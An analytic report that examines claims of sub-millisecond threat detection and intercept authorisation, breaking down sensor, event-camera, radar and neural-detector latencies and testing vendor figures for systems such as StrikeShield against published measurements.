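# Threat detection and intercept authorisation by computer vision in under a millisecond: what current systems can do

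## What the claim says and which steps it covers

Computer vision extracts information from images, such as where an object is, what kind of object it is and how it moves. Armed forces use it alongside radar and infrared sensors to find incoming rockets, missiles and drones. In some weapons, the same electronics also trigger the shot that stops them. Makers throughout this market promote the speed of their products, and some advertise that theirs recognise a threat, or recognise and stop it, in less than a millisecond (a thousandth of a second).

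The claim could mean one of three things. The first is that a trained neural network processes one image in under a millisecond. The second is that a close-in weapon mounted on a vehicle responds in under a millisecond to a rocket about to hit. The third is that the whole sequence from the appearance of an object to the command to fire at it takes under a millisecond, including judging that the object is hostile and deciding to allow the shot. Makers have published figures for the first two, but nobody appears to have published one for the whole sequence.

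### From light to the command to fire

Analysts cut the sequence up in different ways. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a peace research institute in Stockholm, works with target detection, identification, prioritisation and engagement. A finer division into six steps makes it easier to see where a given figure starts and stops:

1. Sensing takes in light, heat or radar echoes and puts out measurements, such as the pixel values of an image.
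2. Detection takes in the measurements and puts out a list of objects, each with a place in the scene and a class, such as drone, bird or rocket.
3. Tracking takes in these lists from successive moments, matches the entries that belong to the same object, and puts out an estimate of its position and velocity.
4. Identification takes in the track and any other evidence, such as a coded radio reply from a friendly aircraft, and puts out a verdict of hostile, friendly or neutral.
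5. Authorisation takes in the verdict and puts out permission to fire or a refusal, which comes either from a person or from a rule that people set in advance.
6. Action takes in the permission and the latest track and puts out the command that launches an interceptor or sets off a charge.

Detection and identification are easy to confuse because people use "recognise" for both. A program can correctly label an object as a drone without identifying whose it is. Tracking needs at least two observations of the object, and the wait between them counts towards the total time however fast the processor is.

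### Four measures of speed

End-to-end latency is the time from an event in the world to the moment the system's output is ready for use. Inference time is the time a trained network takes to turn one input into one output. It excludes sensing, data transfer and action, so it covers little in the list above beyond the computing part of detection. Throughput is the number of inputs a system processes per second. Tail latency is the delay in the slowest few per cent of cases.

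A system can have high throughput and still have high latency. Suppose a processor works on images in batches of 64 and finishes each batch in 64 ms. Its throughput is 1,000 images per second, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as "one millisecond per image", but no result is ready in less than 64 ms. If the images come from one camera that takes 1,000 per second, the first image in each batch also waits 63 ms for the rest to arrive, so its result takes 127 ms. A rocket flying at 300 metres per second travels 38 m in that time.

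MLPerf, a standard suite of tests for machine-learning hardware, measures latency and throughput separately. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes a single-stream test in which the system gets one input at a time and the score is the 90th-percentile latency, the time within which 90% of answers arrive. The score in the offline test is samples per second. *Performance Characterization of using Quantization for DNN Inference on Edge Devices* (2023) reports that the system receives at least 24,576 samples in a single query in the offline test, and that the batch size was adjusted to get as much throughput as the device's memory allowed. A high offline score is therefore not evidence that any one answer arrives quickly.

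Some percentiles can also hide occasional delays. Suppose a detector takes 0.8 ms on 95 frames out of 100 and 20 ms on the other five, because another process has held up the chip. Its median and 90th percentile are both 0.8 ms, so a test scored on the 90th percentile, as single-stream tests are, would not show the stalls. They do raise the average to about 1.8 ms and the 99th percentile to 20 ms. Stalls on one frame in twenty hardly matter for sorting photographs, but they matter much more for a vehicle's defence, which may get only one chance at a rocket.

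### What the makers claim

Gigantor Technologies, a Florida company that builds circuits for running neural networks, provides an example for the single computation. In 2021 it announced a recorded latency of less than half a millisecond. Its circuit takes pixels directly from the source, with no memory store in between, and starts to return outputs while the rest of the frame is still arriving. The company separately reports a throughput of 240 or more high-definition frames per second. Unlike in the batch example, each answer follows its input closely, but the throughput is moderate. At 240 frames per second, frames are 4.2 ms apart, so an object that appears just after the camera has read out its part of the scene can wait about four milliseconds before the circuit receives any pixels of it.

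The recognition task matters just as much. Gigantor's web page, *ARMY Tank Automatic Target Recognition Demo*, has videos in which the product picks out tanks and tells drones from birds, annotated with latencies in fractions of a millisecond. The only latency in the page's text, 0.35 ms, comes from a 2021 demonstration on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Reading a digit is far easier than finding a small drone against a treeline, and a much smaller network can do it. Gigantor says its circuits keep up with the input however complex the model is, but the text includes no latency for a tank or a drone to support that, and no count of missed drones or of birds mistaken for drones. The page also compares the product with Nvidia's Jetson computers, but in frames per second, which measures throughput rather than latency.

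The best-known reaction time for a close-in weapon is that of StrikeShield, an active protection system made by the German company Rheinmetall. It sits on a vehicle, detects an incoming rocket or missile, and destroys or disrupts it before impact. In *Active protection systems*, the defence writer Dean (2024) gives its reaction time "between detection and engagement" as 560 microseconds (0.56 ms) and says that Rheinmetall calls this the shortest of any such system in ambushes and multiple attacks.

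The claimed reaction time varies between sources. SPARTANAT's *Danger recognized, danger averted* (2018), an article on the Active Defence System from which StrikeShield descends, says the system detects and neutralises threats in less than a millisecond. A Rheinmetall press release says the same system acts "within microseconds". The company's later brochure, *STRIKESHIELD HARD KILL ACTIVE PROTECTION SYSTEM (APS)*, says "in milliseconds" and lists no reaction time in its technical specifications. SIPRI, citing a US Congressional Research Service report, also gives a figure of under a millisecond, and notes that details of reaction times were hard to find. All of these figures are makers' claims or repetitions of them. None of the sources provides an independent measurement or defines the moment of "detection" from which the time is measured.

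The sub-millisecond figure most plausibly times only the last stage, after the radar has tracked the incoming object. *STRIKESHIELD APS*, a Breaking Defense paper sponsored by Rheinmetall, reports that the sensors survey an area of about 35 m around the vehicle. A rocket at 300 m/s takes 117 ms to cross that distance and moves 17 cm in the advertised reaction time of 0.56 ms, so the system can observe the rocket for about two hundred times that long. In the older version, according to SPARTANAT, an outer ring of radar detects and classifies the object and computes its path, and an inner ring of optical sensors then confirms when and where it will strike.

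SIPRI cites two figures that fit this reading. A system with a reaction time of 0.5 ms can stop an anti-tank missile launched from as close as 10 m, while one with a reaction time of 300 ms needs the launch to be at least 400 m away. If only reaction time mattered, the faster system could stop a missile launched from 15 cm. The 10 m distance leaves time for other steps, such as sensing and tracking, that the 0.5 ms figure omits.

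The French company Thales is developing a comparable system, Diamant, which also fires a directed blast at the projectile only once it is close. Dean gives its reaction time as less than 0.1 seconds, an upper limit nearly 180 times StrikeShield's figure. Diamant has still intercepted rocket-propelled grenades and guided missiles in trials, from a vehicle moving at up to 70 km/h. One system may be faster, but it is at least as likely that the two firms start timing at different moments, so ranking the systems by these numbers could easily mislead a buyer.

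Published figures for the whole chain are given in seconds. UAS Vision's *New Interceptor Drone has AI Sound Targeting* relays a claim that SECTR, a system that listens for drone motors, can detect and classify a drone and launch an interceptor in under one second. The claim is unusually complete, but its one-second limit is a thousand times longer than a millisecond. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, is seeking AI software to interpret data on missile and space threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), it will accept up to five seconds between the arrival of data and the display of results, and would prefer two. That time does not include authorisation. Lockheed Martin's *Speed Wins Modern Defense* (2026) describes a setting in which "every second counts" and promises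 "instant threat identification", but gives no figure for it.

StrikeShield comes closest to completing the whole chain in under a millisecond, since no person takes part once a rocket is in the air. SIPRI explains that active protection systems assess an object by its speed and trajectory, without identifying who fired it. The crew authorises the system to fire when they switch it on. Full identification and authorisation add almost nothing to the reaction time because people settled both beforehand.

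### How much time an engagement allows

How much a millisecond matters depends on how long the threat takes to arrive, which is its distance divided by its speed. The table's distances, speeds and flight time are round, illustrative values, not the performance of particular weapons.

| Threat | Distance and speed | Time available | Share taken by 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank round from very close | 10 m at 1,700 m/s | 5.9 ms | 17% |
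| Rocket from very close | 10 m at 300 m/s | 33 ms | 3% |
| Rocket from across a street | 35 m at 300 m/s | 117 ms | 0.9% |
| Guided missile from further off | 400 m at 300 m/s | 1.3 s | 0.08% |
| Small drone | 1 km at 50 m/s | 20 s | 0.005% |
| Short-range ballistic missile | flight of about 5 minutes | 300 s | 0.0003% |

People react slowly on the timescale of the top rows. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting equipment delays of 11 ms for the monitor and 7 ms for a fast gaming mouse. Any design that shows a person a picture and waits for a click therefore exceeds one millisecond through equipment delays alone.

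The task was also very easy. A large, high-contrast target appeared every second or two, and participants made the same press each time without having to identify anything. They still missed about 3 per cent of the targets, and about 3 per cent of their presses were false alarms. The 213 ms figure is best treated as a minimum, because an operator who has to work out whether a shape on a display is a hostile or friendly drone will need far longer.

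In the 213 ms a person takes to react, a rocket at 300 m/s travels 64 m and a tank round at 1,700 m/s travels 362 m. If either is fired from closer than that, a person cannot react before it arrives, so any authorisation must be given before the shot. The drone gets only 11 m closer in that time, and the 20 seconds it leaves are more than ninety times the reaction time. Twenty seconds may still be too short for a careful decision, particularly when many drones come together, but any shortfall would be measured in seconds.

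By the same arithmetic, a millisecond of computing matters most at very short range. It is a tenth of the available time when a rocket is 3 m away or a tank round is 17 m away, because either would arrive in 10 ms. At ten times those distances, it is a hundredth. Defense One (2024) reported on a simulated trial in which software could estimate, about 30 seconds ahead, where a manoeuvring threat was going. When the testers cut communication paths without warning, the system took 33 ms to find another route. The operator would hardly notice that delay, but a rocket fired from 10 m away would have arrived by the end of it.

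Against slower or more distant threats, extending detection range gains more time than speeding up a one-millisecond computation. Detecting a 50 m/s drone one metre further out adds 20 ms to the time available, while cutting the computation time to zero would add only 1 ms.

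## What the sensor can capture in a millisecond

Most cameras take at least a millisecond to deliver any data to a processor. A frame camera, the ordinary kind, collects light on its pixels for a set time (the exposure), moves the measured values off the chip (the readout) and repeats the cycle at a fixed frame interval. At 60 frames per second, the interval is 16.7 ms, so an object that appears at a random moment waits 8.3 ms on average for the next frame to start. The exposure and readout of that frame add to the delay.

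In the worst case, the object appears just after a frame has started, and the system has to wait for the next one to start and finish. Alberico, Cannici and colleagues (2025) put this delay at 66 ms, or two full frame intervals, for a camera running at 30 frames per second, before any computing (*Egocentric Event-Based Vision for Ping Pong Ball Trajectory Prediction*).

### Faster frames collect less light

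A higher frame rate shortens the wait but also limits exposure, because a frame cannot normally gather light for longer than the interval between frames. The table shows the effect in a dim scene where each pixel collects 60 photons per millisecond, a figure chosen for illustration. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons varies by about √N from frame to frame even when the scene does not change.

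| Frames per second | Interval, and longest exposure | Average wait for next frame | Photons per pixel | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.3 ms | 16.7 ms | 2,000 | 2% |
| 60 | 16.7 ms | 8.3 ms | 1,000 | 3% |
| 500 | 2 ms | 1 ms | 120 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 0.5 ms | 60 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 ms | 0.05 ms | 6 | 41% |

Haze makes this worse because it scatters light into the line of sight, which reduces contrast. Suppose a distant drone is 5 per cent darker than the sky behind it. At 60 frames per second, the drone reduces a count of 1,000 photons by 50. The random variation is about 32, so the drone is just visible. At 1,000 frames per second, it reduces a count of 60 photons by 3. The variation is about 8, so the drone can't be distinguished from noise. Software can recover it by adding frames together, but capturing 17 frames takes 17 ms, about as long as one frame of the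 slower camera.

In bright daylight, a millisecond of exposure may provide plenty of light. Even then, a camera that runs at 1,000 frames per second and uses its full exposure takes 1.5 ms on average (0.5 ms of waiting and 1 ms of exposure) before readout starts. Higher frame rates also mean moving more data. A sensor with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels produces about 0.5 billion pixel values per second at 60 frames per second and 8.3 billion at 1,000. *Event Vision Sensor* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes reducing the data by reading out only a chosen region of the chip, which helps once something else has established where to look.

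### How an event camera works

An event camera has no frames. Each pixel works independently and repeats the same cycle:

1. It converts the light falling on it into a voltage that follows the logarithm of the brightness.
2. It compares this voltage with a stored reference level.
3. When the difference passes a set threshold, it sends out an event, which consists of the pixel's column and row, a time, and a sign for brighter or darker.
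4. It resets the reference to the new level and continues.

A pixel sends an event when |ln(I / I_ref)| ≥ θ, where I is the current brightness, I_ref the brightness at the last reset and θ the threshold. With θ = 0.2, a rise of 22 per cent or a fall of 18 per cent triggers an event. Because the rule depends on a ratio, it works much the same at dusk and at noon. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Object Detection*, give event cameras a dynamic range of 120 decibels, or about a million to one between the brightest and darkest usable light, compared with 60 decibels, or a thousand to one, for standard cameras. An event camera is therefore less likely to lose a drone in the glare of a bright sky.

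The chip has no frames to date events by, so it gives each event its own timestamp, in microseconds. The precision of these timestamps is different from the camera's reaction time. Lopes, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Event-Based Vision Sensors for High-Speed Optical Instrumentation*, tested a camera built on the IMX636, a current sensor with 1,280 by 720 pixels. They pointed an LED at it, switched the light on and off, and recorded when the events came out. The first event arrived less than 5 microseconds after the change, but the full response lasted much longer. When they shortened the light pulses to tens of microseconds, the pulses they reconstructed from the events were longer than the real ones.

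Some of the delay comes from the readout circuit, which serves one row at a time and timestamps events only when they reach it. Lopes and colleagues cite the maker's figures, which put successive rows about 120 nanoseconds apart. A change that touches all 720 rows therefore takes at least 86 microseconds to read out, still well under a millisecond. The larger delay is in the pixel itself, whose voltage takes longer to settle when there is less light. Qin and colleagues put pixel latency in low light at typically a few milliseconds. Operators can choose faster settings, but these add noise.

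Older measurements are similar. *Event-based Vision* (2019) reports that a pixel in fairly bright light could follow flicker up to about 3 kHz, which makes it comparable to a frame camera with a 300-microsecond exposure. According to *v2e* (2020), typical users could expect a real delay of about one to a few milliseconds, and the USB connection alone took at least a few hundred microseconds. Chips have improved since, but *Pixel Latency Measurements of Event Cameras* (Chassagnol, Blattner et al., *IEEE Transactions on Instrumentation and Measurement*, 2025) notes that makers usually quote a typical latency at one light level, although the true value also depends on the camera's settings and on how many pixels are active. A data-sheet figure in microseconds is therefore a poor guide to the delay at dusk.

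### Why the detector still waits

One event shows only that one pixel became brighter or darker. Li and colleagues explain that a detector generally cannot work out an object's outline from individual events. Most systems therefore gather events over a short window, turn them into something like an image and run a detector on it. Too short a window leaves the outline as a scatter of dots, while too long a window smears a fast object, as a long exposure would.

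Published windows for gathering events are mostly between 5 and 50 ms. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (Magrini, Berlincioni and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone detector that gathers events for 50 ms. A second version processes 1 ms slices, but its network carries information from one slice to the next, so a detection may take longer than 1 ms. Alberico and colleagues found 5 ms enough for both the fastest and the slowest table-tennis shots in their data. Computation took another 1.5 ms, so the total delay is 6.5 ms for a ball that appears as a window opens. The paper gives an "ideal" worst case of 4.5 ms, which is shorter than the 5 ms window alone.

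*Real-Time Drone Detection in Event Cameras via Per-Pixel Frequency Analysis* (Bezick and Sahin, 2026) gathers events for 33.3 ms and then needs about 2.4 ms of computing. A drone that appears at a random moment waits 16.7 ms on average for the window to close, as it would with a 30-frame-per-second camera. The event camera adds detail within the window. Rotor blades darken and brighten a pixel at a regular rate, and the method searches each pixel's events for that rhythm. If blades pass a pixel 200 times per second, a 33.3 ms window contains six or seven passes, but a 1 ms window contains only a fifth of one, which is too little data for any processor to find the rhythm.

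Some tasks can be done with less than a millisecond of events. *Prepare for Warp Speed* (Ramanathan, Milford and Fischer, 2025) describes a program that recognises which part of a known route a vehicle or robot is on. It records which pixels were active in a slice of under a millisecond and looks for the closest match among slices stored from an earlier trip. This works because the camera is moving, so edges all over the view produce events, and because the answer is already in the stored set. A small drone activates only a handful of pixels, and no earlier recording shows where it will be. The result shows that a millisecond of events can carry useful information about a whole scene, but getting information about one small object in it is harder.

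### What event cameras miss and what they add

A pixel sends no events when nothing changes in front of it. Li and colleagues list slow and static scenes among the cases where events alone may not support accurate detection. An object heading straight for the camera is a difficult case for a defensive system because it hardly moves across the view. A drone 0.5 m wide that approaches from 1 km at 50 m/s grows in apparent width by only 5 per cent in the first second.

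A drone's spinning rotors, which a rocket lacks, help with detection because they produce events even when the drone hovers. Bezick and Sahin tested a stationary drone at 10 m and reached an F1 score of 99.6 per cent, where F1 combines the share of drones found with the share of detections that were correct. The method missed the drone when the camera was level with the rotors and saw them edge-on, but found it again at an elevation of 10 degrees.

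Event cameras can also miss low-contrast objects. *Event Cameras Meet SPADs for High-Speed, Low-Bandwidth Imaging* (2024) reports that they need a contrast of more than 15 per cent and that this limits their use in dim light. At that threshold, the hazy drone from the earlier example, which is 5 per cent darker than the sky, would produce no events. A lower threshold would make the pixels more sensitive, but they would also respond more often to random noise.

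The sensor can also record too many events. When the players in Alberico and colleagues' study moved their heads, edges across the whole scene produced events, and the ball became hard to separate from the background. A camera on a moving vehicle has the same problem. Wind-blown leaves, birds, insects, rain and snow also add events. Bezick and Sahin's F1 score fell to 47 per cent in front of a busy street at the default settings, although stricter thresholds removed the cars in an example they show. Qin and colleagues point out that heavy activity can also fill the readout, which makes the timestamps less accurate. Because the sensor's speed depends on most pixels being inactive, an explosion that lit up the whole view could slow it down.

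### Wide view or fine detail

However fast the sensor is, an object has to cover enough pixels to be recognisable. A drone 0.5 m wide and 1 km away subtends 0.5 / 1,000 radians, or 0.5 milliradians. A lens with a 60-degree field of view spreads 1,047 milliradians across the sensor. If the sensor is 3,840 pixels wide, that gives 3.7 pixels per milliradian, so the drone is about 2 pixels across, a dot that could be a bird or a speck of noise. A 5-degree lens spreads only 87 milliradians over the same pixels, which makes the drone about 22 pixels across and can show its body and arms.

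With the 60-degree lens, the drone does not cover 22 pixels until it is within 83 m. At 50 m/s, its flight from 1 km takes 20 seconds, and more than 18 of them pass before it gets that close, which leaves 1.7 seconds for everything else. The delay from the choice of lens is therefore about a thousand times as long as the 16.7 ms frame interval.

Covering the same area as the 60-degree view takes 12 by 12, or 144, 5-degree views. At 60 frames per second, one camera taking a single frame of each would need 2.4 seconds per sweep even if it could turn instantly, and the drone would fly 120 m in that time. Giving the wide camera the same detail as the narrow one would take twelve times as many pixels along each side. On a chip of the same size, each pixel would then have a 144th of the area, and Qin and colleagues note that smaller pixels catch fewer photons and so need longer exposures.

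Magnification also increases motion blur. A drone crossing the view at 50 m/s moves 0.83 m during a 16.7 ms exposure. Through the 5-degree lens at 1 km, that movement smears the image across 37 pixels, which is wider than the drone. A 1 ms exposure cuts the smear to about 2 pixels but again leaves the sensor short of light. The camera could reduce the smear by turning with the drone, but only if the system were already tracking it.

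The same geometry applies to event cameras, which have fewer pixels. On a sensor 1,280 pixels wide, the drone covers 0.6 of a pixel through the 60-degree lens and about 7 through the 5-degree lens. Crossing the wide view at 50 m/s, it takes 16 ms to move one pixel, so there is almost no motion to detect in a single millisecond, however precise the clock. In Bezick and Sahin's longest-range test, at 300 m with a 100 mm telephoto lens, their system had an F1 score of 73 per cent and missed about three drones in ten over 150 frames.

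In *ODD-SEC*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take another approach to coverage by spinning an event camera through a full circle. In outdoor tests, it gave a drone's direction with an average error of less than 2 degrees, which would usually be accurate enough to point a 5-degree lens at the drone. But a spinning camera faces each direction only once per turn, so at ten turns per second, for example, it could take up to 100 ms to face the drone.

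### What radar adds

A single camera measures direction well but cannot measure distance directly. A 0.5 m drone at 1 km looks the same size as a 0.25 m drone at 500 m. Alberico and colleagues could calculate a table-tennis ball's distance from its apparent size because all table-tennis balls are the same size, but drones vary in size.

Radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, which is 6.7 microseconds for an object 1 km away. It measures closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. This shift is largest, for a given speed, when an object flies straight at the sensor, which is the difficult case for an event camera. Radar also works in darkness and in most fog and smoke. Measuring speed accurately still takes time, because two speeds can be told apart only if they differ by at least c / (2fT), where c is the speed of light, f the radar's frequency and T the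 observation time. Magrini and colleagues mention a 35 GHz drone radar. In 1 ms, such a radar can separate speeds 4.3 m/s apart, which is precise enough for a rocket but coarse for telling a slow drone from a bird.

Radar reveals little about what an object looks like, and a small plastic drone returns a faint echo that can resemble a bird's. Many fielded systems therefore use radar to scan a wide area and find an object's direction and distance, then turn a camera with a narrow field of view toward it to capture an image for classification. This avoids searching 144 views for one drone. Turning the camera takes far longer than a millisecond, which is acceptable for a drone that is 20 seconds away. But a rocket fired from across a street arrives in 117 ms, so a system on a vehicle needs sensors that already face in every direction.

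## How long it takes to compute a detection

A detector turns sensor data into a list of objects by preparing the input, running a trained network, removing duplicate detections and passing on the result. Published speeds often include only the time spent running the network. Current detectors take roughly 2 to 12 ms to run the network on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and the other steps can together take just as long.

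### From pixels to a list of objects

If the camera compresses its images, the computer first has to decode them. It then shrinks each image to the network's input size and copies it to the GPU's memory. Copying an uncompressed colour image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels (24.9 million bytes) takes 2.5 ms at 10 billion bytes per second, an assumed but realistic rate. Shrinking the image to 640 by 640 pixels first cuts the copying time to 0.12 ms, but the shrinking also takes time.

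*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical current network, YOLO26, which comes in five sizes from n (nano) to x (extra large). The network lays three grids over a 640-pixel image, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. That makes 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 positions, and at each one the network predicts a box and a score for every class of object.

Many of these boxes surround the same object. Detectors usually remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. In the worst case, NMS compares every pair of boxes, or 4,950 pairs for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. *YOLO26* (2025), an earlier review of the same detector, notes that the overlap limit also needs manual tuning. If the limit is too low, NMS deletes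 the box around one of two drones that fly close together.

YOLO26 can also run without NMS, using a second output layer trained to give one box per object, up to a maximum of 300 boxes. Jocher and colleagues found that running without NMS lowered average precision (AP) by 0.6 to 0.8 points. AP is a standard accuracy score from 0 to 100 that combines missed objects, false detections and poorly placed boxes. With or without NMS, the computer still has to copy the boxes back from the GPU, convert them to positions in the original image and send them to the tracker.

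### What published speeds leave out

*Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) states more clearly than most papers that its timings exclude image decoding, preparation, transfer to and from the GPU, and everything after the network. It also notes that papers on fast detectors often measure speed with 16-bit numbers and accuracy with 32-bit numbers. The speed and accuracy reported in those papers therefore don't describe any single configuration that was tested.

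The omitted steps may account for much of the difference between two figures for RVT, a detector for event cameras. Ramanathan and colleagues cite it as taking less than 10 ms on a commercial GPU. *Bend the Clock* (Sen, Cottereau and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 29.9 ms on an Nvidia RTX 3090, timed from the building of the input to the end of NMS. The GPUs and image sizes may also have differed. Even the longer figure excludes the time to gather events, 33 or 50 ms depending on the dataset.

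*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLO26s, the small version of YOLO26, for finding and counting fruit on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, an Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. One prediction took 13.4 to 15.0 ms, or 67 to 75 images per second. With video decoding, tracking and counting added, the maximum fell to 45 to 54 frames per second, or one frame every 18.5 to 22.2 ms. Because the stages can work on different frames at the same time, a single frame may take longer than 22 ms to pass through all of them.

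### Hardware, precision, batches and image size

A network's speed depends heavily on the chip it runs on. In Jocher and colleagues' tests, the smallest YOLO26 took 1.7 ms on an Nvidia T4, a data-centre GPU from 2018, and 38.9 ms on an ordinary server processor. The largest took 11.8 ms on the T4 and 525.8 ms on the server processor. A newer GPU may well run the smallest network in under a millisecond, so a maker could truthfully claim that speed for the network alone.

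The number of calculations a network performs is a poor guide to how long it takes. The largest YOLO26 model performs 36 times as many calculations as the smallest but takes only seven times as long on the T4, probably because the small network leaves much of the chip idle. Processing images in batches uses this spare capacity, since the chip can load each part of the network once and apply it to many images. This raises throughput but also increases latency.

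Storing numbers with fewer bits reduces the data that the chip has to move. The 9.5 million parameters of YOLO26s occupy 38 million bytes at 32 bits each and 19 million at 16. Dimitrovski and colleagues switched from 32-bit numbers in general-purpose software to 16-bit numbers in Nvidia's optimised software. Energy use fell by about 65 per cent, partly because of the new software, while AP fell by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

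Image size matters most for distant objects. Shrinking a 3,840-pixel-wide image to 640 pixels divides every width by six, so a drone 22 pixels wide on the sensor is less than 4 pixels wide in the network's input, where the smallest grid cell is 8 pixels wide. Jocher and colleagues found that objects smaller than a cell could be left out of training altogether, and they changed the training method to include them. In their test of this change, average precision for small objects rose from 29.0 to 29.6, still less than half the 63.8 for large ones.

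Cutting the image into tiles preserves the detail. An image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels needs 24 tiles of 640 by 640. At 1.7 ms per tile, the smallest YOLO26 model would take 41 ms on a T4, or somewhat less if it processed the tiles as a batch. If radar has already shown where to look, one tile may be enough.

### Measured speeds

Two other designs come closer to a millisecond. *Low-latency Event-based Object Detection with Spatially-Sparse Linear Attention* (Hao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents SSLA-Det, an event-camera detector that updates its output after every event. *HOMI* (Shankaranarayanan H, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes an event camera connected to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for one task. The table compares both with the slower detectors.

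| System and source | Task | Hardware | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n, Jocher and colleagues | Detecting everyday objects | T4 GPU | 1.7 ms | One 640-pixel image |
| YOLO26x, Jocher and colleagues | Detecting everyday objects | T4 GPU | 11.8 ms | One 640-pixel image |
| YOLO26n, Jocher and colleagues | Detecting everyday objects | Server processor | 38.9 ms | One 640-pixel image |
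| YOLO26s, Dimitrovski and colleagues | Detecting fruit | Jetson Orin Nano Super | 13.4–15.0 ms | One prediction |
| RVT, Sen and colleagues | Detecting objects with an event camera | RTX 3090 GPU | 29.9 ms on average | Building the input through to NMS, after gathering events |
| SSLA-Det, Hao and colleagues | Detecting cars and pedestrians with an event camera | One processor core | 0.002–0.007 ms | Updating the answer after one event |
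| HOMI, small network, Shankaranarayanan H and colleagues | Classifying 11 gestures | FPGA | 1.0 ms | Network only, after gathering events |
| HOMI, large network, Shankaranarayanan H and colleagues | Classifying 11 gestures | FPGA | 3.6 ms | Network only, after gathering events |

### What the sub-millisecond systems do

SSLA-Det is the only system in the table that performs full object detection in less than a millisecond per update. But the network needs many events before it can draw a box around an object that has just appeared. Hao and colleagues timed the updates, not the delay between an object's appearance and its first correct box.

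The updates can also fall behind the incoming events. At 2.44 microseconds per event, the fastest version can handle about 410 events per millisecond on one core. The driving recordings that Ramanathan and colleagues used average about 810 per millisecond, so the core would need about 2 ms to process each millisecond of events, and the backlog would keep growing. More cores or a dedicated chip might solve this, but the published measurement covers only one core.

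SSLA-Det is also less accurate than slower detectors. Its best AP on a standard set of driving recordings was 37.5, while the best detectors that first gather events into an image score above 50. The test left out boxes less than 20 pixels wide, so the result is weak evidence of how well SSLA-Det would detect small, distant drones. Hao and colleagues attribute most of the missed objects in their examples to a lack of motion relative to the camera.

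HOMI has the simpler task of classifying a 128 by 128 pixel image as one of 11 gestures, without locating or counting objects. Its smaller network has about 16,000 parameters, 150 times fewer than the smallest YOLO26, and fits entirely in the FPGA's own memory. It takes 1 ms, plus 0.142 ms to transfer the image, and gets 88.5 per cent of gestures right. The larger network gets 94 per cent right but takes 3.6 ms.

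HOMI gathers events into an image before either network starts, and the accuracy figures come from images of 20,000 events each. Gathering that many in one millisecond would require a stream of 20 million events per second. At the rate in the driving recordings, gathering them would take 25 ms, although HOMI's sensor has more pixels and could fill an image sooner. Shankaranarayanan H and colleagues suggest that running several copies of the larger network in parallel could bring its latency below a millisecond. Four copies could accept a new image every 0.9 ms, but each answer would still take 3.6 ms.

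Ramanathan and colleagues do not report a computing time for their place-recognition program, so "sub-millisecond" describes only the length of its event slices. With slices of 0.125 ms, the stored route contains about 5.8 million slices, and a new slice has about 89 active pixels. Comparing the new slice with the whole route takes about 516 million pixel checks. Keeping only one stored slice in 2,048 reduces this to about 250,000 checks, which a fast processor might finish in under a millisecond, but it also lowered the share of correct matches by about 24 per cent.

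Other sub-millisecond systems also avoid the hardest part of detection. Ramanathan and colleagues cite a 2023 system that estimates depth in under 0.5 ms on Loihi 2, an Intel neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate nerve cells. They also cite a 2025 system that estimates motion across the image in tens of microseconds on specialised hardware. Both measure points in the image but don't determine which points belong to one object or what that object is. Another system they cite tracks an eye in under a millisecond, but it works on the assumption that there is an eye to find.

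Li and colleagues call verified low-latency detection on neuromorphic chips an open challenge. Most detectors that imitate nerve cells still process events in image-like groups, largely because researchers train them on GPUs in fixed time steps. The chips may eventually make detection much faster, but the results on depth and motion are weak evidence that they already do.

### Large vision-language models

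Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are much slower. They write their answers in small pieces of text, and the chip normally has to read the whole model from memory for each piece. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits occupies 14 billion bytes. Reading it once from memory that delivers a trillion bytes per second would take 14 ms, so an answer of 20 pieces would take 280 ms. With memory eight times as fast, the answer would still take 35 ms. These times exclude processing the image, which the model has to do first.

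A fast detector can follow a written prompt without this delay. Jocher and colleagues describe YOLOE-26, a version of YOLO26 that looks for whatever the prompt names. The prompt stays the same from frame to frame, so a computer can process it once, before the video starts. The largest version scored an AP of 40.6 on a test with a large vocabulary of everyday objects. A slower vision-language model could still help a person study a drone that is 20 seconds away.

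### Why the slowest cases matter

The time to compute a detection varies between inputs. Sen and colleagues found that RVT took 29.9 ms on average, but one computation in ten took longer than 37.3 ms. In two of their three datasets, a new window of events is ready every 33.3 ms. If the timings are similar there, more than one computation in ten is still running when the next input arrives. After a 40 ms computation, the next one starts 6.7 ms late. An average computation leaves 3.4 ms to spare per cycle, so the detector takes about two more cycles to catch up.

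On a small computer such as the Jetson, the main processor and the GPU share memory, so recording video or updating a display can delay the detector. A separate GPU has its own memory but still depends on the main processor to prepare its input. Tests that run the detector alone don't measure these delays.

Heat can slow every step, because most chips reduce their clock speed when they get too hot. If the clock falls to 60 per cent of normal, a computation of 14 ms can take 23 ms. The slowdown may begin only after the chip has run for several minutes in a sealed case in the sun, so a short test on a cool bench would not reveal it.

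Crowded scenes also add work because NMS has more boxes to compare. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the detector, states that the version without NMS takes the same time regardless of the number of objects. When much of the scene moves, an event camera's images can fill faster than the network can process them, and Shankaranarayanan H and colleagues warn that HOMI can then lose events. HOMI's circuits save time by skipping zeros, so a busy image, which has fewer zeros, will probably take longer.

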